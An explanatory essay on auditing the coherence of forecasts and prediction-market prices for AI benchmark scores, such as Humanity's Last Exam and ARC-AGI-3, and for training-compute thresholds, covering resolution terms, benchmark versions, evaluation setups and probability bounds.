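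A person's coherence on one topic was a weak predictor of their accuracy on others, so Collins and colleagues don't recommend coherence as a general test of ability. Weighting people's forecasts by coherence also doesn't protect against those who are confidently wrong, because their answers can be perfectly coherent.

These were mostly questions of fact, and forecasts of AI milestones may behave differently. But the result suggests that when collecting a threshold ladder from a group, it is better to mix the levels among unrelated questions than to show them in a single list. Mixing them produces more violations, but the organiser can repair these by pooling the answers, and can use the size of each person's violations to decide whose answers should count for more.

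## Applying the checks to AI benchmark forecasts

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, according to Anthropic's announcement of 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). About two weeks later, the best score on the leaderboard of Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, was 54.8%, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. These figures don't conflict, because they come from different tests of different abilities. Anyone who treats them as one quantity will find contradictions between coherent forecasts and may miss real contradictions.

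### Checking that the quantity is the same

Before comparing two benchmark forecasts, it is worth writing down six things about each question:

- the version of the benchmark;
- the tools that the model may use;
- the test setup, meaning the software that passes tasks to the model and manages its memory;
- who has to report the score;
- the cut-off date, including the hour;
- the resolution source, which is the page the judge will consult.

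These details matter a lot for Humanity's Last Exam. R&D World (2026) collected the scores that Anthropic had reported for its models by June. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives results from the testing company's own runs of the exam. Scale's leaderboard excludes tools, and Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* attributes widespread confusion about the record to that exclusion.

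| Who reported the score | Model and conditions | Score | Highest multiple of five reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | 74.2% | 70% |
| Anthropic, by May | Claude Mythos Preview, with tools | 64.7% | 60% |
| Anthropic, June | Claude Mythos 5, without tools | 59.0% | 55% |
| Artificial Analysis, August | Claude Fable 5, its own test | 55.5% | 55% |
| Scale Labs, late November | Best on the leaderboard, without tools | 54.8% | 50% |

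hugobowne, in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Anthropic's description of what "with tools" meant for Mythos Preview. The model could search the web, open pages and run code. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, and had another model read the transcripts and mark down any answer that seemed to come from such a site. Tools raised the score by about eight points, from 56.8% to 64.7%. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, so it set a company record under one condition and narrowly missed it under the other.

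The choice of grader can also affect the score. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to mark the answers, while Scale uses OpenAI's o3-mini and warns that a different grader could cause small differences. On 2,500 questions, 54.8% is 1,370 correct answers and 55% is 1,375, so a contract on reaching 55% on Scale's leaderboard could depend on how the grader marks five borderline answers.

The exam also has several versions. Scale fixed the standard one at 2,500 questions in April 2025, after removing errors and questions that a model could easily look up. The Center for AI Safety maintains another version, HLE-Rolling, whose September 2026 release includes a year of corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Corrections should raise scores and harder questions should lower them, so a score on HLE-Rolling doesn't reliably indicate the score on the original.

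News summaries seldom include all of this. In May 2026, Octagon AI's page on the Kalshi contracts gave the state of the art as 3–13%, 44.7%, 46.4% and 64.7% in different places. The 3–13% range was badly out of date, and the other figures came from different testers or conditions.

Questions about different quantities can constrain each other when a yes to one guarantees a yes to the other. For example, a contract on a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot reaching 55% in 2026 stood at 37 cents, according to Orrery's *Resolution Risk*. If that contract pays, a contract on any model reaching 55% must also pay, provided that both use the same source and deadline. The Kimi contract should therefore cost no more than the general one, which traded at 89 cents in August. These prices are coherent, and dividing them gives a 42% chance that a Kimi model reaches 55% if any model does. However,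 Orrery showed no trading in the Kimi contract over the previous day, so the figure is weak evidence of what traders believed.

### Kalshi's ladders for Humanity's Last Exam

In August 2026 Kalshi listed contracts on the exam for the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. Seven of the prices were as follows, in cents on the dollar.

| Score to reach | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
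| 50% | 96–97 | – |
| 55% | 89 | – |
| 60% | 66 | – |
| 65% | 37 | – |
| 70% | – | 69 |
| 85% | 9 (bid 4, ask 48) | – |
| 95% | – | 6 (bid 11, ask 18) |

Seven contracts make 21 pairs, but only 12 are comparable. Ten are within the 2026 column, and one is within the 2027 column. The last pair spans the two columns, because 85% by the end of 2026 implies 70% by the end of 2027. All 12 pairs are in the right order.

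The quotes were not all taken at the same time, which weakens some tests more than others. The 60% and 65% contracts are priced 29 cents apart, so the quotes could mask a violation only if prices moved by about 29 cents between them. The 50% and 55% contracts are only seven or eight cents apart, and ordinary trading could move prices that much.

Comparing a contract's price with its own bid and ask avoids this problem, as long as they appear together. The last trade in the 95% contract was at 6 cents, but somebody was offering to pay 11, so the 6 was out of date and the real price was between 11 and 18 cents. The last trade in the 85% contract, at 9 cents, was within the quotes, but the quotes were 44 cents apart. Reaching 85% can't be more likely than reaching 65%, so the ladder narrows that range a little, from 4–48% to 4–37%.

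Older prices from the same ladder contain two false alarms. In May, Octagon AI listed last trades of 7 cents for reaching 90% and 6 cents for the easier 85%. But it listed "Yes" at 7 cents and "No" at 94 cents for both contracts, so trying to profit by buying "Yes" on 85% and "No" on 90% would have cost $1.01 for a guaranteed payout of only $1. Octagon also showed the 70% contract at 0%, far below the 21% for the harder 75% level. "Yes" on 70% was for sale at 31 cents and "No" at 70 cents, so the zero probably meant that nobody had traded the contract yet.

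Octagon's own model, which the site publishes next to the market prices, gave an 8.6% chance of an AI model reaching 85% and the same chance of one reaching 90%. These forecasts are coherent, but they imply that if a model reaches 85%, one is certain to reach 90% in the same year.

The steps between levels in the August ladder look more reasonable. For a model scoring at least 50%, the chance of reaching 55% was about 92%. The chance of reaching 60% after 55% was 74%, and the chance of reaching 65% after 60% was 56%. Moving the last two prices five cents in opposite directions would change that final figure to 45% or 69%, so the unsynchronised quotes do not support a finer judgement.

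The two deadlines have no level in common, but they still imply something about 2027. The chance of reaching 65% by the end of that year must be at least the 69% for reaching 70%. The chance of reaching 65% in 2027, if no model does so in 2026, is therefore at least

(0.69 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 51%.

The same bound applies to reaching 70%, because the chance of reaching 70% in 2026 can be no higher than the 37% chance of reaching 65%. If both prices were wrong by five cents in the direction that lowers the bound, it would fall to 38%. Either way, traders who accepted these prices expected progress in 2027 even after a disappointing 2026.

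### Whether the November score settled the contracts

A score of 74.2% is above every threshold up to 70%. If Anthropic's announcement were enough to settle the contracts, those on 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% would all have paid at once.

The terms make that doubtful. In Octagon AI's summary, a model has to achieve the score "with the outcome verified by" a website of the Center for AI Safety, so an announcement by Anthropic is not enough by itself. The answer depends on whether the Center's site lists the score. The summary does not mention tools.

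The earlier prices are good evidence that traders understood this. By May, Anthropic had reported 64.7% with tools, which would have settled the 60% contract if company scores counted. Yet that contract cost 56 cents in May and 66 in August. The 55% contract still cost 89 cents, although Anthropic's scores without tools and the best result from Artificial Analysis had passed 55% by then. The 50% contract was still trading too, and the market closes early once a model reaches the level, so the official source had not yet shown 50% unless Kalshi was slow to act.

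An auditor who took 64.7% as the official record would have objected that traders gave a 66% probability to something that had already happened. If 64.7% had been the right quantity, the objection would have been strong. Unsynchronised quotes would not have explained the discrepancy either, because a contract on a level that the source has already shown is worth a dollar whenever it is quoted.

For a comparable contract, on ratings in what is now Arena, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time each day, counts only values after the contract's issue and before the stated date, and ignores revisions after expiration. A score that appeared at noon and disappeared before the next morning's check would not count. The summary of the exam contract also uses the word "before", so a score that first appears on 31 December may be too late. Contract terms can also change. Kalshi has notified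 the US futures regulator of amendments to its rules on settlement and on modifying contracts.

Good Judgment Open's question on the same exam resolves from the Center's dashboard on 18 December. If the dashboard shows a score of at least 60% that day, and Kalshi's source shows the same figures, Kalshi's 60% contract will pay out. The contract could also pay out if the score is below 60% that day, because a model could first reach 60% on 22 December. A forecaster who has checked that the two sources match should therefore give Kalshi's contract at least as high a probability as a dashboard score of 60% or more on 18 December.

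### When the benchmark changes

The people who run a benchmark can also change its best score to date, even when nobody has tested a better model.

For example, the second version of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released on 12 June 2026, corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) across all tiers, which raised scores.

Suppose a model had solved 20 of the 48 private problems in the old version of Tier 4, or 42%. Epoch AI removed seven problems, so the new version has 41. If the model had failed all seven, its score would rise to 20 out of 41, or 49%. If the old answer key had also wrongly rejected its answers to six of the corrected problems, its score would rise to 26 out of 41, or 63%, passing both 50% and 60% without any change to the model.

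A coherent threshold ladder stays coherent when the benchmark is corrected, but its probabilities may then refer to a version that no longer exists. A 30% forecast of reaching 60% on the old version doesn't imply a definite probability for the new one. A forecaster who expects a correction can account for it, but needs to know whether the judge would accept a score on the corrected version.

Small benchmarks also have gaps between possible scores. On 41 problems, with one attempt at each, 34 correct answers make 82.9% and 35 make 85.4%. Reaching 83%, 84% and 85% are therefore the same event, and a forecaster who gives them different probabilities is incoherent. The usual ordering check would not notice this as long as the probabilities fell from one level to the next. (Averaging several runs would make scores between these values possible.)

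In *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, Metaculus asked 143 forecasters about four tests before September 2026. It resolved three of the items, at 91 for ARC-AGI-2, 87.4 for OSWorld-Verified and 81.9 for the Vals Index, and annulled the one on FrontierMath Tier 4. The question's page gives no reason. The June correction is a plausible cause, since it came before the deadline and left two versions of the score, but that is a guess.

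The possibility of annulment weakens the ordering rule in a way that is easy to miss. A forecast on a question that may be annulled is really a forecast of the answer if the question stands. Suppose that a judge would annul the easier of two questions if the benchmark were corrected, but would let the harder one stand. A forecaster sees four possible futures:

| What happens | Probability | Easier question | Harder question |
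|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, and a model reaches both levels | 30% | Annulled | Yes |
| No correction, and a model reaches both levels | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| No correction, and a model reaches only the easier level | 10% | Yes | No |
| No correction, and no model reaches either level | 50% | No | No |

The harder question has a 40% chance of resolving yes. The easier question has a 20/70, or 29%, chance if it is not annulled. These forecasts are coherent even though the harder question has the higher probability. A trader who sold the harder contract for 40 cents and bought the easier one for 29 cents would not be guaranteed a profit, because in the case shown in the first row, the exchange would refund the 29 cents and the trader would owe a dollar on the harder contract. The ordering rule is safe only if the same events would annul both questions.

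Smaller changes happen without any announcement. Scale's score for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 45.90% in February 2026, according to a table in *Humanity's Last Exam* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and 46.44% in May, according to Octagon AI. A contract on reaching 46% could have gone from no to yes even though the model's name had not changed.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar interactive environment. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A contract on reaching 80% would therefore resolve yes or no depending on which setup it counts, and a headline would probably leave out which setup was used.

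| Entry | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Its provider's | 97.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| Tufa Labs | The 2026 ARC Prize competition | 72.56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |

(The Claude scores are from thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and the competition result is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.)

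The leading model also depends on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra leads if developers may use their own setups, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup.

The way the software handles memory can change a score by about 30 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the official setup discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3% when OpenAI used two settings that preserved the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, so whether it led depended on which GPT-5.6 Sol score counted. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described a standard setup in which a model can select notes to carry forward.

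François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are open to every customer but rejects software made specifically for the benchmark. A forecaster still needs to know which of these a particular contract allows, and whether the judge will ask ARC Prize or decide alone.

Forecasts for different setups can still constrain each other. Any result that counts for a question about the standard setup also counts for a question that accepts any verified setup. Someone who gives a 40% chance to a score of 90% on the standard setup must therefore give at least 40% to that score when any verified setup counts. No such rule connects the standard setup with the adapted one, although the adapted scores were always higher in these examples.

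Published results for a fixed model and setup can also change. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on OpenAI's in September, and that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. In November, thezvi gave the score on OpenAI's setup as 98.6%. The revision may explain the difference, or the figures may come from separate runs. A contract on reaching 99% would have paid out if the judge had used the September figure, but might not have in November.

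### Scores that nobody can reach

A forecast can pass every ordering check and still assign probability to an impossible score. RE-Bench, which tests AI systems on research engineering tasks, gives a score of 1 for matching a reference solution and higher scores for beating it. The highest attainable score is about 1.82, but some respondents to a 2025 AI Digest survey forecast scores above that.

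Suppose a respondent gave a 10th percentile of 1.2, a median of 1.6 and a 90th percentile of 2.0. These are in the right order, but the 90th percentile implies more than a 10% chance of a score above 1.82, which is impossible. The smallest repair is to reduce the 90th percentile to 1.82. If the respondent had given probabilities instead, any positive probability of reaching 1.9 would be penalized whatever happened. For example, a forecast of 5% would incur a squared penalty of 0.0025, compared with no penalty for a forecast of zero.

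The mistake is about a fact, and calling it a failure of reasoning would be harsh, since a respondent could easily have known that 1 was the reference score without knowing the maximum. The maximum was available before the forecast resolved, so an organiser can prevent the mistake by printing it beside the question.

The highest achievable score on the exam may be below 100%. Scale expects leading models to reach a "noise ceiling" on the original questions. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. If those questions made up 15% of the exam and the estimate were right, these errors alone would make 4.5% of the answer key wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would then score 95.5%. Similar errors in other subjects would lower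 its score below Kalshi's 95% level.

This ceiling is less strict than the one on RE-Bench. A model could score above it by giving the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because the questions and answers had leaked into its training data, or if the Center corrected the key. The ceiling is therefore a reason to doubt a price of 11 to 18 cents for 95%, but it does not make the price incoherent.

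### What surveys ask for

Survey respondents can give a median, several percentiles, or probabilities for fixed levels, and the format determines which mistakes anyone can find later. AI Digest's 2025 survey, its 2026 successor and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel between them collect all three kinds of answer.

| Answer | What it says about reaching a level | Checks it allows |
|---|---|---|
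| A median for one date | One level with a 50% chance | Current record, maximum score |
| Medians for several dates | One level with a 50% chance for each date | The same, and no median may fall |
| Several percentiles for one date | One level for each percentile | Percentiles in order, record and maximum |
| Probabilities for several levels | The chance of reaching each level | Ordering, and the steps between levels |
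| Probabilities for several levels and dates | A reach table | All of these, and the steps between dates |

(The checks against the record and between dates assume a best score to date on a fixed version of the benchmark.)

Medians are quick to collect and hard to get wrong, so they are a poor test of a forecaster's reasoning. Someone who gives a median of 60% for a benchmark can coherently give either a 1% or a 40% chance of reaching 80%. Percentiles give more information about the upper end of the distribution, where the RE-Bench errors would show up. Fixed levels suit readers who care about a particular milestone, but the organiser has to choose levels that will still be informative when the survey ends.

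Comparing answers across question formats can also reveal incoherence. If a respondent's 90th percentile for the best score is 70%, their probability of a score above 70% can be no more than 10%. An answer of 25% to a separate question about reaching 75% would contradict that. Few people would notice the contradiction if the two questions were on different pages, so a pair like this is a useful hidden test.

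Surveys often publish the group's median answer. If every respondent gives reach probabilities in the right order, the medians will be in the right order too, because lowering every number in a list cannot raise its median. The medians are then coherent, by the earlier argument for reach tables. If the published medians are out of order, at least one respondent's answers must be too, provided that the same people answered both questions.

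Probabilities for ranges of scores don't have this property. Suppose that three experts divide their probability among a low, a middle and a high range:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Expert C | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each expert's forecasts are coherent, but the medians sum to 30%. If the survey had asked for the chances of reaching at least the middle range and of reaching the high range, the answers would have been 20%, 90% and 90% for the first question and 10%, 10% and 80% for the second. The medians, 90% and 10%, are coherent. An organiser who plans to publish medians should therefore ask for the chance of reaching each level. If the survey asks about ranges, averages are safer, because the averages of coherent forecasts always sum to 100%.

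### Near-identical contracts at different prices

Equivalent contracts can have different prices on different exchanges. This complicates comparisons across exchanges, which are useful because a ladder on one exchange often lacks levels that another has. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes matched equivalent contracts across ten exchanges and found that their prices differed by 2–4% on average, even after allowing for what a trader would actually have paid. They attribute the gaps mainly to obstacles to trading across exchanges. For example, a trader needs money on both exchanges and can't use a contract from one to settle a position on the other.

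A difference of three cents between levels on separate exchanges is therefore weak evidence that anyone has reasoned badly. Larger differences are worth examining, and a simple inequality shows what they imply. For any two contracts A and B,

P(A) − P(B) ≤ P(A resolves yes and B resolves no).

If a forecaster accepts prices of 66 cents and 50 cents for two contracts on reaching 60%, the forecaster must see at least a 16% chance that the higher-priced contract pays and the other doesn't. Futures in which both resolve yes add equally to the two probabilities, so they don't affect the difference. A 16% chance is hard to defend if the contracts have the same version, tools, source and deadline, but it may be too low if companies' own scores count for one of them.

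Benchmark contracts with similar headlines can have very different terms and prices. Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%* lists a contract on Humanity's Last Exam at 4 cents, with Scale's leaderboard as the source and 30 June 2026 as the deadline. Kalshi's contract on 55% cost 63 cents in May. By the inequality, these prices imply at least a 59% chance that Kalshi's contract would pay and Accrue's would not. A forecaster could easily accept both prices, because Kalshi's contract covered every company's models, ran for six more months and had a different source.

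The same reasoning applies to a pair that seems to break the ordering rule across exchanges. The earlier trade, with a bid of 45 cents on the harder level and an ask of 41 cents on the easier one, locked in a profit only because both contracts were on one exchange with matching terms. Across exchanges, the trader could lose on both contracts, for a total of 96 cents, if the harder contract's source reports a score with tools and the easier one's does not. A 4% chance of this would reduce the expected profit to zero if the pair otherwise earned only its minimum profit of 4 cents.

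### How to audit a benchmark ladder

For a list of forecasts or prices on one benchmark, the checks are easiest in this order:

1. Write down the version, tools, setup, reporter, cut-off and resolution source for each question. Keep questions that differ in separate tables, and compare across tables only when one question accepts everything that the other accepts.
2. Look up the best score on the resolution source itself. Levels at or below it should be at 100% in a reach question, and levels above the maximum possible score should be at zero.
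3. For a market, collect bids and asks from the same moment. Treat the last trade as a clue, and discard it if it lies outside the current quotes.
4. Compare neighbouring levels and deadlines. In a market, look for a bid on the harder milestone that exceeds the ask on the easier one. For a small benchmark, check whether two levels require the same number of correct answers.
5. Calculate the steps between levels and between dates, and ask the forecaster about any that look strange. Repeat the calculation with each price moved by a few points to see whether the strangeness remains.
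6. Ask what would happen if the organisers corrected the benchmark, changed the standard setup or stopped reporting scores. If the questions have different rules for these cases, the ordering rule may not apply.
7. Repair only the violations that are left, and keep the original numbers beside the repaired ones so that readers can see what changed.

For most ladders, the reading in step 1 will take longer than all the arithmetic. If time is short, checking three contracts using their full terms is better than checking thirty using only their titles.

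## Applying the checks to training-compute forecasts

Anyone can look up the best score on a benchmark, but AI companies seldom disclose how much compute they used to train a model. Forecasts of training compute therefore start from an estimate of the current value.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10²⁷ operations, more than 50 million times the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for GPT-1 in 2018, so the estimate lies between 9 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. In a September 2026 summary of its data, Epoch AI still listed xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

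These figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. A company's newest model does not always use the most compute. GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Units can also differ. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) counts in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so 10²⁷ operations is about 11.6 million petaFLOPS-days.

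Some forecasts are about the size of the largest training run, and others are about how many models exceed a fixed level of training compute. Lawmakers care about the number of models. The EU AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

### From counts to the largest run

Write N(C,T) for the number of models released by date T that took more than C operations to train. Then

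N(C,T) ≥ 1 exactly when the largest run released by T is above C.

A forecast of the count therefore implies a forecast of the largest run. It also implies forecasts of lower-ranked runs. For example, N(C,T) is at least 10 exactly when the tenth-largest run is above C.

The count can't rise as C rises and, if it is cumulative, can't fall as T moves later. The same rules apply to every percentile of a count forecast, for the reasons given earlier for record quantities.

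Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, ran 1,000 simulations. Each projected the total compute for AI, set aside a share for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Operations above | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
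| 10²⁵ | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10²⁸ | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

All the numbers are in order. They had to be, because the counts are in order within every simulated future, and so their percentiles must be too. A violation would have meant a bug or a copying error.

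The percentiles also limit the probability that the largest run exceeds a given size. By the end of 2026, the median count of runs above 10²⁷ is 2, so at least half of the simulations had such a run. The 5th percentile is 0, so at least 5% had none. The chance of a run above 10²⁷ by then is therefore between 50% and 95%. By the end of 2027 it is at least 95%, because the 5th percentile has risen to 1.

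The chance that a training run passes 10²⁸ FLOP is at most 5% by the end of 2027 and at least 50% by the end of 2028. If no run has passed that threshold by the start of 2028, the chance that one does so that year must be at least (0.50 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 47%.

Subtracting one year's percentile from the next year's generally doesn't give the percentile of the increase, although subtracting averages does give the average increase. The 95th percentile for the number of models above 10²⁵ rises from 201 to 306 during 2028, and Kumar and Manning cite such increases as evidence that growth accelerates. But the difference of 105 is not the 95th percentile for new models in 2028, because the simulations with the most models by the end of 2027 need not be the ones that add the most in the following year.

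### Comparing two sets of projections

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. These counts are for the start of each year, whereas Kumar and Manning's are for the end. Epoch AI's forecast of 80 for 2028 and Kumar and Manning's forecast of 81 therefore refer to dates a year apart, although the numbers are almost identical.

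| Date | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | between 80 and 235 |

The last entry follows from applying the ordering rule to Epoch AI's medians for the start of 2028 and the start of 2030.

With the dates matched, Epoch AI's median for the end of 2027 is near the top of Kumar and Manning's 90% range. Neither forecast is incoherent, but they disagree, and a reader can't simply adopt both. A median of 47 puts at least half of the probability on 47 or fewer models, and a median of 80 puts at least half on 80 or more, which would leave none for the numbers in between.

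Part of the gap may come from differences in which models are counted. Both forecasts start from Epoch AI's database of notable models, but Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because they share a training run. Neither forecast is a count of the models the EU will regulate. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act doesn't apply to models available only in other jurisdictions, and that it may apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

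Epoch AI also describes a "conservative" scenario with 10 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and an "aggressive" one with 80. It calls these plausible extremes but gives no probability for either, so they can't be checked as the ends of a probability interval. Within each scenario, the first model above 10²⁶ must still appear no later than the first above 10²⁸. The first model above 10²⁸ appears in 2029 in the conservative scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2027 in the aggressive one, in each case after the first above 10²⁶.

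### Thresholds that move with the largest run

A regulator could instead cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay fairly steady.

A count of models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run can fall over time, even if nobody withdraws a model. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and eight models, including that one, are above the cut-off of 5 × 10²⁵. A new run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP raises the cut-off to 6 × 10²⁶. The count then falls from eight to one, because all eight earlier models are below the new cut-off.

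Kumar and Manning's figures cover only the models released in each year, so they can also fall. The drop in their median from 31 in 2024 to 14 in 2025 is therefore not a problem.

The link to the size of the largest run also disappears. The largest run is always within a factor of ten of itself, so "at least one model is within a factor of ten of the largest" is certain whatever the size of that run.

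Some ordering checks still apply to moving thresholds. A model within a factor of three of the largest is also within a factor of ten, so the wider band must contain at least as many models. Fixed and moving thresholds can also constrain each other. If the largest run is no bigger than 10²⁷, the factor-of-ten cut-off is no higher than 10²⁶, so it covers every model above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning gave at least a 95% chance that no run would pass 10²⁷ by the end of 2025, so in nearly all of their simulations the moving threshold should have covered at least as many of that year's models as the fixed 10²⁶ threshold. Their median counts are consistent with this, at 14 models for the moving threshold and 7 for the fixed one.

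### One question with two answers

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks for the probability that a US developer trains a model with at least 10²⁷ operations before 1 June 2027, and the probability that a non-US developer does. Both can happen, so the probabilities need not sum to 100%.

Call the two probabilities p and q. The chance that anyone does it is at least the larger of the two, because either event is enough. It is at most their sum, because adding them counts the futures in which both happen twice:

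max(p, q) ≤ P(anyone) ≤ min(p + q, 100%).

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a US developer will cross the threshold and a 15% chance that a non-US developer will. The chance that at least one developer will cross it must then be between 80% and 95%. If no non-US developer will cross it without a US developer also doing so, the chance is 80%. If the two events are independent, it is 1 − 0.20 × 0.85, or 83%. It is 95% only if the two events can't both happen, which is hard to believe because developers buy similar chips and copy one another's methods.

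The bounds also work in the other direction. Anyone who accepts Kumar and Manning's minimum of 50% for a run above 10²⁷ by the end of 2026 must also give at least 50% to such a run by June 2027. Answers of 35% and 10% would then be incoherent, because together they allow at most 45%.

The split between US and other models may miss some models. The RAND Forecasting Initiative suggests finding US models by filtering Epoch AI's database for those whose country "is exactly" the United States, and the others by filtering for those whose country "has none of" the United States. A joint model from an American and a British organisation would match neither filter. If the administrators followed the filters literally, the chance that at least one model qualifies could exceed p + q by the chance that only such a joint model does.

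### Prices for runs in China

In January 2025, play-money traders on Manifold gave a 57% chance that a training run in China would exceed 10²⁶ operations before 2026, according to the related questions listed on Manifold's *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model*. They gave a 44% chance of one above 10²⁷ before 2028 and a 66% chance before 2030.

The ordering rule constrains only one of the three pairs. The 44% must not exceed the 66%, and it doesn't. The rule doesn't constrain the 57% against either of the others, because the 57% is for a lower level and an earlier deadline. No price is given for a run above 10²⁶ before 2030, but its probability had to be at least 66% to be consistent with these prices.

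A copy of the list from February has more prices, and some of them conflict.

| Operations above | Before 2025 | Before 2026 | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 77% | – | 82% | – | – |
| 10²⁶ | – | 57% | 85% | 85% | 82% |
| 10²⁷ | – | – | – | 44% | – |

Of the 21 pairs, 11 are comparable, and three of those fail. Traders thought a run above 10²⁶ before 2027 was more likely than one above 10²⁵ by the same date. They also thought a run above 10²⁶ was less likely before 2029 than before 2027 or before 2028.

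Each violation is only three percentage points. In the nearest coherent table, the four prices involved (82%, 85%, 85% and 82%) all become 83.5%, and the rest stay the same. Small errors like these are easy to explain on a play-money site, where traders have little reason to compare questions, but they would be embarrassing in a single forecaster's table.

### The market with a missing range

The main question on that page was about the best language model with freely available weights on 1 July 2025. Traders divided their probability among ranges of training compute. The displayed ranges include 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ at 33% and 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ at 25%. No displayed range covers 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶, and the displayed prices sum to 98.9%.

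Perhaps the list left out a range with the remaining 1.1%. In that case the chance of a value of at least 10²⁶ was 36%, and the chance of at least 3 × 10²⁶ was 34.9%. The steps between levels make this suspicious:

| Step | Conditional probability |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 52% |
| 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ | 97% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 28% |

It is unlikely that anyone believed the middle step was nearly certain but the steps on either side were not, so a wrong label is a better explanation. If the 25% belonged to 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶, the chance of at least 3 × 10²⁶ was 9.9% instead of 34.9%. If it belonged to everything from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, the chance was somewhere between those figures. Arithmetic can't determine which range the traders had in mind, so it is sensible to ask whoever wrote the question before using any probability near the gap.

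Even with correct labels, these prices would be weak evidence about the largest open-weight run, because the training compute of the current best model can fall as well as rise. The displayed prices implied about a 68% chance that the best model would be at or above 3 × 10²⁵. But Meta had already released the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10²⁵. If that estimate is right, the largest open-weight run was already above 3 × 10²⁵.

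### Crossed, or known to have been crossed

The February list of Chinese runs gives a price of 77% for a run above 10²⁵ before 2025, although 2025 had already begun. Traders were therefore betting on what somebody would find out about past runs. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 includes GLM-4, a Chinese model from January 2024, at an estimated 1.2 × 10²⁵. If that estimate is right, a Chinese run had crossed the threshold a year before traders priced it at 77%.

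A training run crossing C by date T is a different event from a reliable source reporting by T that one has. If the source is right, the report implies the crossing, so the report can't be more probable. A forecaster who gives the crossing a 70% probability, and thinks that 60% of such crossings would be reported by T, should give the report 42%. Two people who forecast 70% for the crossing and 42% for the report may therefore agree.

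Sources can also be wrong. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 but thinks the true figure was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. In the same list, it names 33 models above 10²⁵ and mentions 22 more that it believes are below that level but can't rule out.

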